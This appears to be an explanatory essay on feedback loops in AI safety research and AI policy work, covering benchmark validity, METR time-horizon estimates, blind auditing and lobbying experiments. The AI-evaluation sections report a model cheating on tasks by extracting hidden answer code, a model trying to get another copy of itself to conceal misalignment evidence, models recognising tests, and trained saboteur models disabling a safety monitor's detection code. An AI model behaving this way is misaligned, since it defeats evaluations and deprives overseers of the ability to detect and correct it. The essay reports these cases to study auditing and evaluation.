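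In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ:

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

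0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09

Lower is better, so anyone using the Brier score to compare calibration would think the second model had improved, when it only knows more.

These problems arise when people compare different models. A researcher who tries two methods on the same model holds its capability roughly constant, and Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for that purpose. So an experimenter's own feedback can be sound even when the trend across models, which outsiders are more likely to see, is misleading. If larger models really do believe fewer falsehoods, a high correlation with capability reflects an improvement in safety, but safety researchers can't take credit for it.

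The correlations come from models available in 2024, and newer models might give different ones. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability, so they recommended that designers of new safety benchmarks measure and report whether theirs are. In 2025, Ren and several of the same colleagues published MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy. The distinction matters because a model that says something false by mistake isn't lying.

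Models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the 12 models studied would rate a test transcript as more test-like than one from ordinary use 76% to 89% of the time. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will make it look safer than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. It also cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. A test can therefore still be useful when a model recognises it, but evaluators need to check whether recognition changed the result.

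### A capability measure that stopped working

Measures of capability matter for safety too, because developers use them to decide when a model needs stronger precautions. One of the best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes people.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

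- Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

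Time horizons were hard to interpret even before this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

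The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons also greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and thinks the overstatement is partly because automatically scored benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. These should be more like real work, but people will often have to judge the results, which makes the test slower and more subjective.

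### Better tests

A better test of safety methods would use faults that arise naturally, unlike the planted ones in AuditBench. Examples from GPT-5.6 Sol include the cheating that METR saw and incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR added that far fewer visible faults in a future model could be a bad sign, since the model might have learned to hide them. A fall in the number of observed faults is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how many went unnoticed.

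Two independent teams could estimate how many faults have not yet been found by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 10 faults and the other finds 12, and 6 of these are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 12 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about 4 have not yet been found. However, a fault that is hard for one team to find will usually be hard for the other, so the true number could be much higher.

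*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's checks on new models with a blind audit, in which the researchers knew which models were faulty but the auditor didn't. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. When someone asked one of the saboteurs to repair a crashing safety monitor, the model stopped the crash by disabling the code that detected misbehaviour.

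An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and Bowman then had two hours to review the results. He identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Someone labelling the five models by tossing a coin would get all five right about once in 32 attempts. But three saboteurs are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since an auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time.

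The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three. It had usually spotted sabotage in individual conversations but lost this evidence when it averaged or summarised thousands of them, so Bowman had to find it by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. The test was also easy in one respect, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. They suggest trying models that conceal their aims or recognise tests, which would be closer to the cases Wentworth worries about.

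Researchers can also record their predictions before an experiment to learn which of their beliefs need revising. This makes it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that the result was obvious, as some people did about the insecure-code finding. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their agents, 12 of the project's co-authors made forecasts. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and the agents fixed nearly all the errors they encountered.

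It takes many forecasts to show whether someone has good judgement. The co-authors' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that was right for each paper and the results were independent, both papers would miss that mark 49% of the time (0.7²), so the two rejections hardly test the estimate. Researchers can also improve their record by forecasting only easy questions. And nobody can score a forecast about a much more capable system until that system exists.

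Adoption by developers shows whether a method is useful outside its original experiment. Researchers can get some idea of what developers want before they start from documents such as Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which lists problems that its alignment team would like others to study. But developers may choose a tool because it is cheap or improves their current products. They have less commercial reason to adopt a defence against a failure that those products don't yet show, so low adoption is weak evidence against research on such failures. Even when a method is widely adopted, companies might have developed it without outside researchers.

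## Why do policy workers learn so slowly whether they made a difference?

Most attempts to change a policy produce no change for years, which gives the people behind them little to learn from. The best figures come from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), which followed 98 issues in Washington for about four years each. The researchers drew organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, favouring those that lobbied most, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently, so that the sample would include typical issues as well as famous ones. The answers ranged from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers who visit nursing homes. The fieldwork ran from 1999 to 2002 and included interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials.

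| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Someone who wanted change therefore had about a 30% chance of seeing any within two years, and about 40% within four. On 62 of the 98 issues, advocates were already working before the first two years the researchers studied, and were still working afterward.

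Advocates who want to keep a policy as it is succeed when it doesn't change. But most policies survive, so it's hard for these advocates to tell whether theirs would have survived without them.

These figures are only a rough guide to AI policy. They describe one country 25 years ago and mostly cover issues that involved Congress. Governments may act faster on AI, and they decide more AI policy inside ministries and agencies.

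### Long waits and short openings

The political scientist John Kingdon explained the wait by describing three "streams" that mostly run separately: problems that people notice, solutions that specialists develop, and politics, including elections and the public mood. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon's main insight was that an idea can get onto the agenda when the three come together in a brief "policy window". A crisis or a persistent advocate can open a window.

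Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone uses them. Policymakers' attention often moves to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so advocates need to have one ready. Kingdon, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, wrote that successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

Groups learn little while they wait for a policy window, because nothing happens whether their plan is excellent or useless. Suppose that a window on some issue has a 20% chance of opening each year. The chance that none opens in five years is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about a third of well-prepared groups would spend five years without testing their work. Many of the others would get only one test in that time.

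Baumgartner and colleagues' results fit this pattern of long periods with little change followed by sudden shifts. When policies changed, they usually changed a lot, and all ten issues that first moved in the second two years ended in significant change.

People close to an issue can be badly wrong about when policy will change. In 2001, a lobbyist who supported American sanctions on Cuba told the researchers that Fidel Castro was "on his last legs" and that he expected dramatic change within six months to a year. In late 2007, Castro was ill and had handed power to his brother, but he was still alive. Farm groups opposed to the sanctions had reintroduced their bill to open trade in every Congress since 2001 without coming close to passing it. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* also warns that policy windows are hard to predict, and advises people to build expertise and contacts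 so they can act quickly when one opens. This is sensible preparation, but it doesn't shorten the wait for feedback.

Policy work can matter a great deal even if it shows few results for a long time. Teles and Schmitt, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, give the example of "don't ask, don't tell", the American rule that barred openly gay people from military service. Its repeal in 2010 followed a long period of persuasion and litigation. For most of that time, an outsider would have seen little sign of progress.

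### Shared results and adaptive opponents

When a policy does change, so many people have usually worked on it that it is hard to tell from the result how much any one of them contributed. Baumgartner and colleagues counted 2,221 important advocates across their 98 issues, or about 23 per issue, and roughly 40% of the advocates were government officials. They grouped advocates who wanted the same outcome into 214 "sides", which had about ten members on average. Everyone on a side gets the same result, regardless of how much they did or how well they did it.

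Policy workers can't rerun a ten-person campaign without one of its members to see how much that person contributed. In a machine-learning experiment, by contrast, a researcher can remove one component, run the system again and see how much worse it does.

Opponents make it even harder for policy workers to judge their work by the result, because a strong push for change tends to provoke a strong defence. The resources of the two sides had a correlation of 0.44 on issues where policy stayed the same and 0.40 on issues where it changed. In the fight over permanent normal trade relations with China, the opponents had the House Democrats' entire vote-gathering operation. The supporters had the White House, three former presidents, many businesses and the Republicans in both chambers, and they won. A group can therefore do better work than it did the year before and still make no progress, because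 its opponents increased their efforts in response.

Opponents also learn, so lessons about which tactics work go out of date. According to Teles and Schmitt, flooding Congress with phone calls was once a good way to show mass support but became nearly useless once everyone did it. Public-interest lawsuits were a powerful new tactic in the 1970s and became somewhat less effective as their targets organised to fight back.

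The political system can change while policy workers wait for results. Congress passed the Tax Reform Act of 1986 when American parties were weak and cross-party coalitions were common, and Teles and Schmitt think that tactics suited to those conditions would make little sense in today's polarised Congress. A policy worker who waits ten years for a result may learn what would have worked under conditions that no longer exist. Technical researchers have a milder version of this problem when people invent new jailbreaks, but they can test an old safeguard against a new attack the same afternoon.

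### Health reform and cap-and-trade

Teles and Schmitt compare two of the largest American campaigns of the 2000s. One, for health care reform, went back decades and included a well-known failure in the early 1990s. Advocates spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and publicity. They worked out the main features of a plan and gave it to presidential candidates. They also held talks for years with interests, such as small business, that could have blocked it. By 2007 they had set aside tens of millions of dollars for grassroots pressure on particular legislators. The Affordable Care Act became law in 2010.

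The campaign for cap-and-trade, which limits total carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit, was similar. It lasted more than a decade. A former vice president made an Oscar-winning film about climate change, a wide range of well-funded environmental groups agreed on a single policy, and many large companies supported it, but the bill never reached the Senate floor.

Teles and Schmitt say the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck", because similar money and similar strategies led to opposite results, and issues often reach the agenda in ways that have little to do with anyone's campaign. They allow that one side may have carried out its plan with more skill or enthusiasm. Even then, they argue, other advocates could learn little from the result about which tactics to use.

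We can't tell which difference mattered by comparing two campaigns that differ in dozens of ways. The grassroots money or the talks with small business may have decided the outcome, but the environmentalists had advantages too. Reasons are easy to find once the outcome is known, and if the results had been reversed, people would probably be drawing lessons from the film.

Some of what looks like luck to an advocate is a more powerful person's choice. In Baumgartner and colleagues' statistical model, existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving two years when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. The administration pushed for change on only 12 issues, and presidents may choose issues where they expect to win, so their support may matter less than these numbers suggest. Still, few advocates can decide what a president cares about, and a change in White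 House priorities can make a good campaign fail or a mediocre one succeed.

### What one law can teach

Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 40% to 45%. For a law that affects a whole country, that could be an excellent use of money. To detect an effect of this size, one would compare bills that had such a campaign with similar bills that didn't. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect), the number needed in each group is roughly:

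(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530

That makes about 3,060 bills in all. Splitting Baumgartner and colleagues' whole sample into two halves of 49 would give a standard error of about 10 percentage points on the difference, which is twice the effect. An auditing researcher can collect results on this scale. AuditBench, for example, ran its agent 896 times with each set of tools. No advocacy group will ever run 1,530 campaigns. The calculation also understates the difficulty for policy workers, because it assumes that the bills are independent of one another, when a single election can cause many to fail at once.

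The outcome of a single bill should therefore barely change anyone's mind about whether the campaign works. If a donor thinks the campaign is equally likely to have this effect or none, their confidence that it works should rise from 50% to 53% if the bill passes (0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40)) and fall to 48% if it fails. Even if the campaign does have this effect and never causes a bill to fail, eight out of nine bills that pass would have passed without it (0.40 ÷ 0.45).

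Measured effects can be larger than this and still be hard to distinguish from random variation. Baumgartner and colleagues report that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. The side with more of a given resource, such as lobbying money or members, got what it wanted between 45% and 56% of the time.

Resources do seem to matter. The same researchers estimate that when a side seeking change moves from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to its opponents, its chance of getting some change within two years rises from 17% to 32%. They found no significant effect after four years.

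The two findings are compatible. If half of all campaigns had a 17% chance of success and half had a 32% chance, the average would be 24.5%. Knowing which half a campaign belonged to would explain only 3% of the variation in results (0.075² ÷ (0.245 × 0.755)), and the rest would look like luck. Detecting a gap of this size would take about 125 campaigns in each group. Most single organisations supply only part of a side's resources, so their own effect would probably be even harder to detect.

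Besides the final vote, advocates can see early signs of progress, such as co-sponsors for a bill, a smaller reform or a measure passed in one state. If these signs were reliable, advocates could learn from far fewer campaigns, but Teles and Schmitt doubt that they are. A win in one state may depend on local conditions. A small reform can persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem and exhaust the activists who wanted more, and an early victory can alert the opposition.

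On the other hand, Teles and Schmitt credit state welfare reforms in the 1980s and early 1990s with encouraging policymakers to try bigger national changes. The same kind of early success can bring the final goal closer or push it away, and an advocate may not know which has happened until much later. Early success may therefore not be a valid measure of progress, and running more campaigns of the same kind wouldn't solve that problem.

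### Work that nobody sees

Secrecy makes this worse. CeSIA co-founder Charbel-Raphaël Segerie switched from technical safety to governance two years before writing *The invisible side of AI governance*, and says he at first found the private side of the work alien and slightly distasteful. He estimates that 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible, and guesses that the figure is about 90% for policy work inside governments.

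These conversations are private because officials confide in people they trust, and they would soon stop talking to an organisation that published them all. In France, he thinks, two or three people in the executive matter more for AI policy than the whole parliament. They work in places such as the president's office, the prime minister's office and a few ministries. *Ministerial Cabinets* (Achin and Dulong, 2022) describes the role of ministers' advisers as opaque.

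Even specialists can't tell who achieved what. Segerie's essay includes a long list of questions about this, such as who convinced Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI was risky, who got rules for general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act, and who set up the whistleblower channel at the EU's AI Office. Segerie writes that CeSIA took part in some of the events on his list, but that for many of them he doesn't really know the answer. A colleague suggested that public campaigners may have made it possible for insiders to push at all, and Segerie partly agrees. If someone who does this work for a living can't say who succeeded, a newcomer has little chance of studying how they did it.

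The commenter who called attribution in this work very hard to measure also doubted that CeSIA had caused even the results it took some credit for. The commenter thought that Segerie should give more weight to his own uncertainty and that he underestimated the harm a group can do by playing politics without much experience.

Segerie answered that they disagreed less about attribution than it seemed. He edited the essay to say that CeSIA had not been in the vast majority of those rooms. He said that anybody could check the results he did claim, either already or soon. These were amendments to a G7 questionnaire for AI companies, a section of a UNESCO draft, a popular video interview and an opinion poll. He replied to the point about inexperience that most of the essay was about how to avoid that harm, and that CeSIA takes advice from people who know politics.

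The edit resolved most of the commenter's worry about credit. It did not resolve the complaint that invisible work has "no correction loop", because even bad work damages nobody's reputation. Since only three or four officials matter, one clumsy group could make them stop listening to everyone, and the other groups might never learn why. The commenter also feared that advisers will avoid unwelcome topics to stay trusted. The proposed remedy was to keep doing private work but be open with officials about what one thinks and why.

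Policy workers get some feedback, so "no correction loop" seems too strong. Segerie himself changed his methods after seeing how meetings went. He used to open with urgent talking points, which he calls "the bazooka", but found that he built better relationships by making himself useful first. When an official stops replying, that is also feedback, even if it is hard to interpret.

But the commenter is right that this feedback rewards being useful to officials, and an adviser can become very useful to them without making anyone safer. Segerie also warns that an insider who never explains the real risks ends up as a sycophant. A language model trained on human ratings has a similar problem, because it improves at whatever the raters notice. Even this feedback may not last, because the adviser's contacts can lose their jobs at the next election.

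### After the law passes

A law passes late in the campaign for it, but before it has had much effect. Someone still has to enforce it, companies have to change what they do, and the change has to last. Teles and Schmitt point out that airline deregulation and the American market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide survived strong early opposition, while the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was gradually undone. When each reform passed, its supporters had equally good reason to think they had succeeded.

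A change of government can undo a success quickly. In 1997 the top lawyer at the US Department of the Interior issued an opinion that allowed only one ore-processing site for each mining claim, and environmentalists praised it as a limit on the damage from large mines. The mining industry failed to get a bill reversing it through the House, and by the end of 1999 had won an exception for only one mine. After George W. Bush took office, his appointees rescinded the policy. An evaluator would have rated the environmentalists' work much higher in 1999 than in 2002.

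Other successes are real but tiny compared with the goal. Health professionals had worked for many years to get insurers to cover hearing tests for newborns when, in 1999, Congress funded 22 grants to states of roughly $150,000 each. They regarded this as a first step. The number of babies tested would depend on whether they could also win more money for the states, persuade insurers to cover the tests and get state laws passed.

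AI laws go through the same sequence. Segerie expects the success of the EU's AI Act to depend on how well the AI Office carries it out, on the political will of the Commission's digital department, and on whether the responsible commissioner is willing to fine companies during a geopolitical crisis. The Act also leaves out some of what worries him, such as models that a company uses only internally. Somebody who worked for years to get a clause into the Act knows that it is in the text, but may wait years more to learn whether it changes any company's behavior, however well they wrote it.

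### Where policy workers learn faster

Some policy work does give quick feedback. A UNESCO working group was drafting a report on red lines, meaning things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. The draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems themselves behave. CeSIA objected and drafted a section on behaviour, which the working group added. CeSIA could see its own text in the document, which is clearer evidence of influence than most lobbyists ever get.

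Codes of practice can also give policy workers early feedback. The EU's code for general-purpose AI went through several public drafts in under a year, so anyone who proposed a clause could look for it in the next version. Adopted wording is only a proxy for reduced risk, but people can check for it while they still remember why they proposed it.

Policy workers can also tell more clearly whether they made a difference when few people oppose them. A law to reduce needle injuries in American hospitals passed both chambers without an opposing vote, and Baumgartner and colleagues found no later effort to repeal it. Its supporters could then stop lobbying and check whether injuries fell.

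Changing a government's whole position takes much longer. Segerie describes the US administration as hostile to AI governance at the United Nations, and says that if this continues through 2028, much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait. The same few people can therefore learn within months whether they influenced a paragraph, but wait more than two years to learn whether they influenced American policy.

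As in technical research, the quickest feedback tends to come from easier problems. Officials most readily accept a new clause that is close to what they already believe, and Segerie says that insiders settle for the best improvement they can get while public campaigners aim for something larger. A policy worker who chose projects for their quick feedback might get very good at amending documents but never find out whether a government could have been persuaded to change its position.

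## What have experiments on lobbying and advocacy shown?

Advocates can test many of the smaller steps they take long before a major law passes, such as asking for meetings, briefing legislators and getting constituents to write in, even though nobody can rerun the vote itself. They often approach hundreds of people in the same way, so they can choose by lottery whom to approach. If the people who got an email, for example, later behave differently from those who didn't, by more than chance would explain, the email caused the difference. This solves the problem of attribution for that one step.

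The number of officials limits what these experiments can detect. As with bills, detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,530 cases in each group. Congress has only 535 members, so experiments on it can detect only large effects. State legislatures have more than 7,300 members in total, which is enough to detect smaller ones. Nobody could learn much by randomising the two or three French officials who, in Segerie's view, matter most for AI policy.

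Legislators also talk to each other. If those who get a briefing pass it on to those who don't, the two groups end up more alike and the briefing looks less effective than it was.

### Who gets a meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donating to politicians gets people better access to Congress. Comparing donors with non-donors can't settle this, because people tend to give to politicians who agree with them, and those politicians may like to meet them even without a donation.

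In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 offices in the House of Representatives, all from one party, to seek support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked each office to meet about a dozen of the group's local members. All of these members had given money to political campaigns, but the group told only 64 offices, which the researchers picked at random, that they were donors. It described them to the other 127 as constituents and kept the emails otherwise the same.

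The two groups of offices were about equally likely to grant some kind of meeting (48% and 43%), but requests that used the word "donor" were more likely to lead to a meeting with someone senior. A member of Congress or a chief of staff agreed to meet in 8 of the 64 offices that received those requests (12.5%), compared with 3 of the 127 other offices (2.4%). A gap this large would be very unlikely if the word made no difference (p = 0.006). Its exact size is uncertain because there were only 11 such meetings, and a rough 95% interval runs from 2 to 19 percentage points.

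The experiment quickly gave CREDO Action a clear result about meetings, because the researchers counted any office that hadn't replied within three weeks as a refusal. But it showed almost nothing about whether meetings helped the organization win co-sponsors for its bill, which was why it wanted them. Only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two experimental groups, and Kalla and Broockman say that nine is too few to show whether access helps. Several of the offices that signed up had never answered the request for a meeting. The House never voted on the bill.

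### Messages from constituents

Two experiments measured legislators' votes. In the first, which Daniel Bergan published in 2009, randomly chosen state legislators in New Hampshire received an average of about three emails each in favour of a bill. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on how much such campaigns achieve, reports that the emails raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points, although one of its footnotes gives 12. Bergan called the effect of email campaigns "substantial" in a conclusion reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009). Each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails may have far more influence there than in Congress.

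In the second experiment, reported in *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) worked with a nonprofit in Michigan that supported a bill requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. Callers phoned residents, described the case of a boy who had killed himself after an assault, and offered to connect them to their state legislator for free. The researchers randomly assigned each legislator to receive no calls from the campaign or a planned 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none. The effect was no larger for those assigned 65 calls than for those assigned 22, but the experiment was too small to compare these groups reliably.

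When calls make each legislator 12 points more likely to vote for a bill, the bill's chance of passing can rise by much more or much less than 12 points. In a chamber of 100 members, calls to all of them would add about 12 votes. That would be enough to pass a bill that otherwise had 45 votes, but not one that had 30, and a bill with 60 would pass anyway. Few other groups were active on the Michigan bill. Each call might matter less on an AI bill if companies and campaigners on both sides were already phoning the same offices.

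*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two experiments to estimate that changing the outcome of one vote would take 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. The messages to Congress would cost about $58 million, counting the value of volunteers' time, with a 90% interval from $4 million to $500 million. The writer would rather spend $30 million on such messages for a federal AI safety law than on additional alignment research, but admits to not having estimated what the research would achieve.

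The top of that interval is 125 times the bottom, and even this may understate the uncertainty. The model extrapolates from Michigan to Congress by scaling up for population and then doubling the result, and neither experiment tested that method. The evidence consists of one bill in each of two states, a limitation noted in the essay. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, says that relatively little is known about advocacy campaigns and urges citizen groups to run their own experiments.

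Campaigners can get much larger samples by studying their supporters instead of legislators, which lets them measure even small effects precisely. In 2019, the main group campaigning against Brexit in the UK randomised emails to 119,362 supporters to test whether the emails affected how many of them wrote to their Members of Parliament (MPs). *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, reports that they did. But letters from constituents are one step further from policy than legislators' votes, and a group that learned to produce more letters would still need to know whether MPs took any notice.

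### Briefings from lobbyists

Much AI policy work consists of giving officials expert information about a proposal. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments on this kind of lobbying, conducted with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures. In each, the lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators information about pending bills or budget items. The researchers then checked which legislators publicly supported the proposals.

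| Who did the lobbying | Public support measured | Without the briefing | With the briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled veteran, in person | Co-sponsoring veterans' bills | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| A college's lobbyist, by email | Tweeting for education funding | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| The same lobbyist a year later, by email and post | Tweeting for education funding | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| President of a colleges' association, by email | Tweeting for student aid | 0% | 0% |

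None of the lobbyists made legislators measurably more supportive. The first result is quite informative because the veteran knew the legislature well and met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. After adjusting for differences between the bills, Camp and colleagues estimated his effect at −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1, so a true gain of more than about 3 points would be surprising. The fourth experiment also rules out a large effect, even though nobody tweeted. If the email persuaded 3% of legislators to tweet, there would be about a 5% chance (0.97⁹⁶) that none of the 96 recipients did.

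In the first experiment, a member of the legislature's nonpartisan staff gave the same information to other legislators, who co-sponsored 26.7% of the bills he briefed them on. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators respond to information but are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist.

This experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. By chance, the staff member's briefings included two popular bills unusually often. Adjusting for this reduced his estimated effect from about 10 points to 4.0, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018) provides better evidence. It describes an experiment a year earlier in which the same staff member briefed legislators in the same chamber, raising co-sponsorship by about 5 points.

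Two other experiments that Camp and colleagues summarise also suggest that the messenger and the setting matter. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee had no effect on state legislators, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their staff to dinner, but not by talking to them in the capitol building. This fits Segerie's experience with French officials.

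Lobbying may still be useful despite the null results. The lobbyists made contact only once or twice on each proposal, after its content was largely settled, and lobbying may matter more during drafting. The measures could also miss private help. One legislator replied to an email, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair." That conversation could have helped the college more than several tweets, but the researchers had no way to count it.

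### Giving research to mayors

The most encouraging result for policy researchers comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments in Brazil. In the first, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early-childhood programme would improve children's test scores in their own municipality. They had tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn the result of a real study of such a programme. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They offered more for larger studies and generally moved their estimates towards the results, though about a quarter didn't change their estimates.

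The second experiment tested whether research changes what governments do. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors attended a convention for people about to take office. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they used such reminders. About 32% of the control group did, and attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points.

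Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they were younger and better educated than those who stayed away. Comparing them directly with the other mayors would have mixed the effect of the session with the effect of being that kind of mayor. Instead, Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, and in effect divided the difference by the share who attended:

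effect of attending = effect of the invitation ÷ share who attended ≈ 3.9 ÷ 0.379 ≈ 10.3 points

This assumes that an invitation made no difference to mayors who ignored it. That is only approximately true, because the researchers later emailed those mayors a summary, though few opened it. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about zero to 21, and the real effect could be much smaller than 10.

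Reminder letters are also an easy policy to adopt, because they are cheap and uncontroversial, and a Brazilian mayor can introduce them without a vote in Congress. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a simple recommendation, with no research behind it, would have worked as well. The experiment gave a clearer answer than most policy workers ever get, but the interviewers needed ten months just to reach people by phone. An AI developer might release several new models between the session and the result.

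### Can political practitioners predict what works?

Most political practitioners rely on judgement built up over years rather than on experiments like these. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested one part of that judgement in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They collected 172 written political messages and asked practitioners and members of the public to predict which would persuade people. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, both groups did barely better than chance, and the practitioners did no better than the public.

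This could be because someone who writes a campaign message never sees how the same voters would have reacted to a different one. They can work on twenty campaigns and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

But another explanation is that some results are hard for anyone to predict. The differences between messages may be small or depend on details that nobody can judge in advance. Machine-learning researchers get much clearer feedback from their own experiments, yet those in Wen and colleagues' study were also about as accurate as a coin toss when predicting the results of other people's experiments. Clear feedback doesn't seem to guarantee good forecasts, so practitioners' poor forecasts aren't strong evidence that they lack feedback. The practitioners were also predicting the effects of messages to the public. A lobbyist who has known an official for ten years might predict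 that official's reactions quite well.

Practitioners who can't predict which message will work can still test several and use the best. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments that 51 American campaigns ran on their own advertisements in 2018 and 2020. The campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people, or roughly 800 for each advertisement. Hewitt and colleagues argue that this testing makes advertising money more effective and so mainly helps the campaigns with the most money.

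Campaigners testing advertisements in surveys are in much the same position as a researcher comparing training methods. They have several options, a score for each and enough trials to reduce the noise. They also have a similar problem with validity, because people who watch an advertisement in a survey may have forgotten it by election day.

### Experiments on AI policy

In *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe an experiment on how to get legislators' attention on AI. Working with an AI think tank in late 2021, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the US. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information and others only described the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. They recorded who clicked on links to further material and who signed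 up for or attended a webinar. Stories were as effective as expert information at engaging legislators, even on such a technical subject.

A think tank could use this result immediately and repeat the experiment whenever it had something new to send. But a legislator may click on a link out of curiosity or to prepare arguments against the proposal. Schiff and Schiff also did their fieldwork about a year before ChatGPT's release, when most politicians were much less familiar with AI.

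Legislators may react differently now than they did in 2021. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025) notes that early AI policymaking in the US appeared bipartisan, and examines whether this is changing, using a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. If AI becomes a partisan issue, a message that interested both parties in 2021 might appeal to only one. But a survey can't show how a briefing would change a legislator's mind, and there appear to be no published experiments from 2025 or 2026 on briefing or persuading policymakers about AI.

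Such experiments would be practical. An advocacy group could randomise which state legislators it briefs on an AI bill, then compare how many briefed and unbriefed legislators ask for a second meeting or co-sponsor the bill. It could count the meeting requests within weeks and the co-sponsors by the end of the session, so policy workers may not always have to wait years for a clear signal.

It would be much harder to estimate from that signal how much risk had fallen. In Brazil, other researchers had already run trials of the reminder letters, and the mayors heard that letters raise tax compliance by about 12%. If attending a session makes a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send them, each mayor who attends should on average raise compliance by about 1.2% (0.10 × 12%). An AI policy group has no comparable figure, because no trial has measured how much an AI reporting law or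 a licensing rule reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The group would also need to know whether a few more votes would pass the bill, whereas a mayor could simply send the letters.

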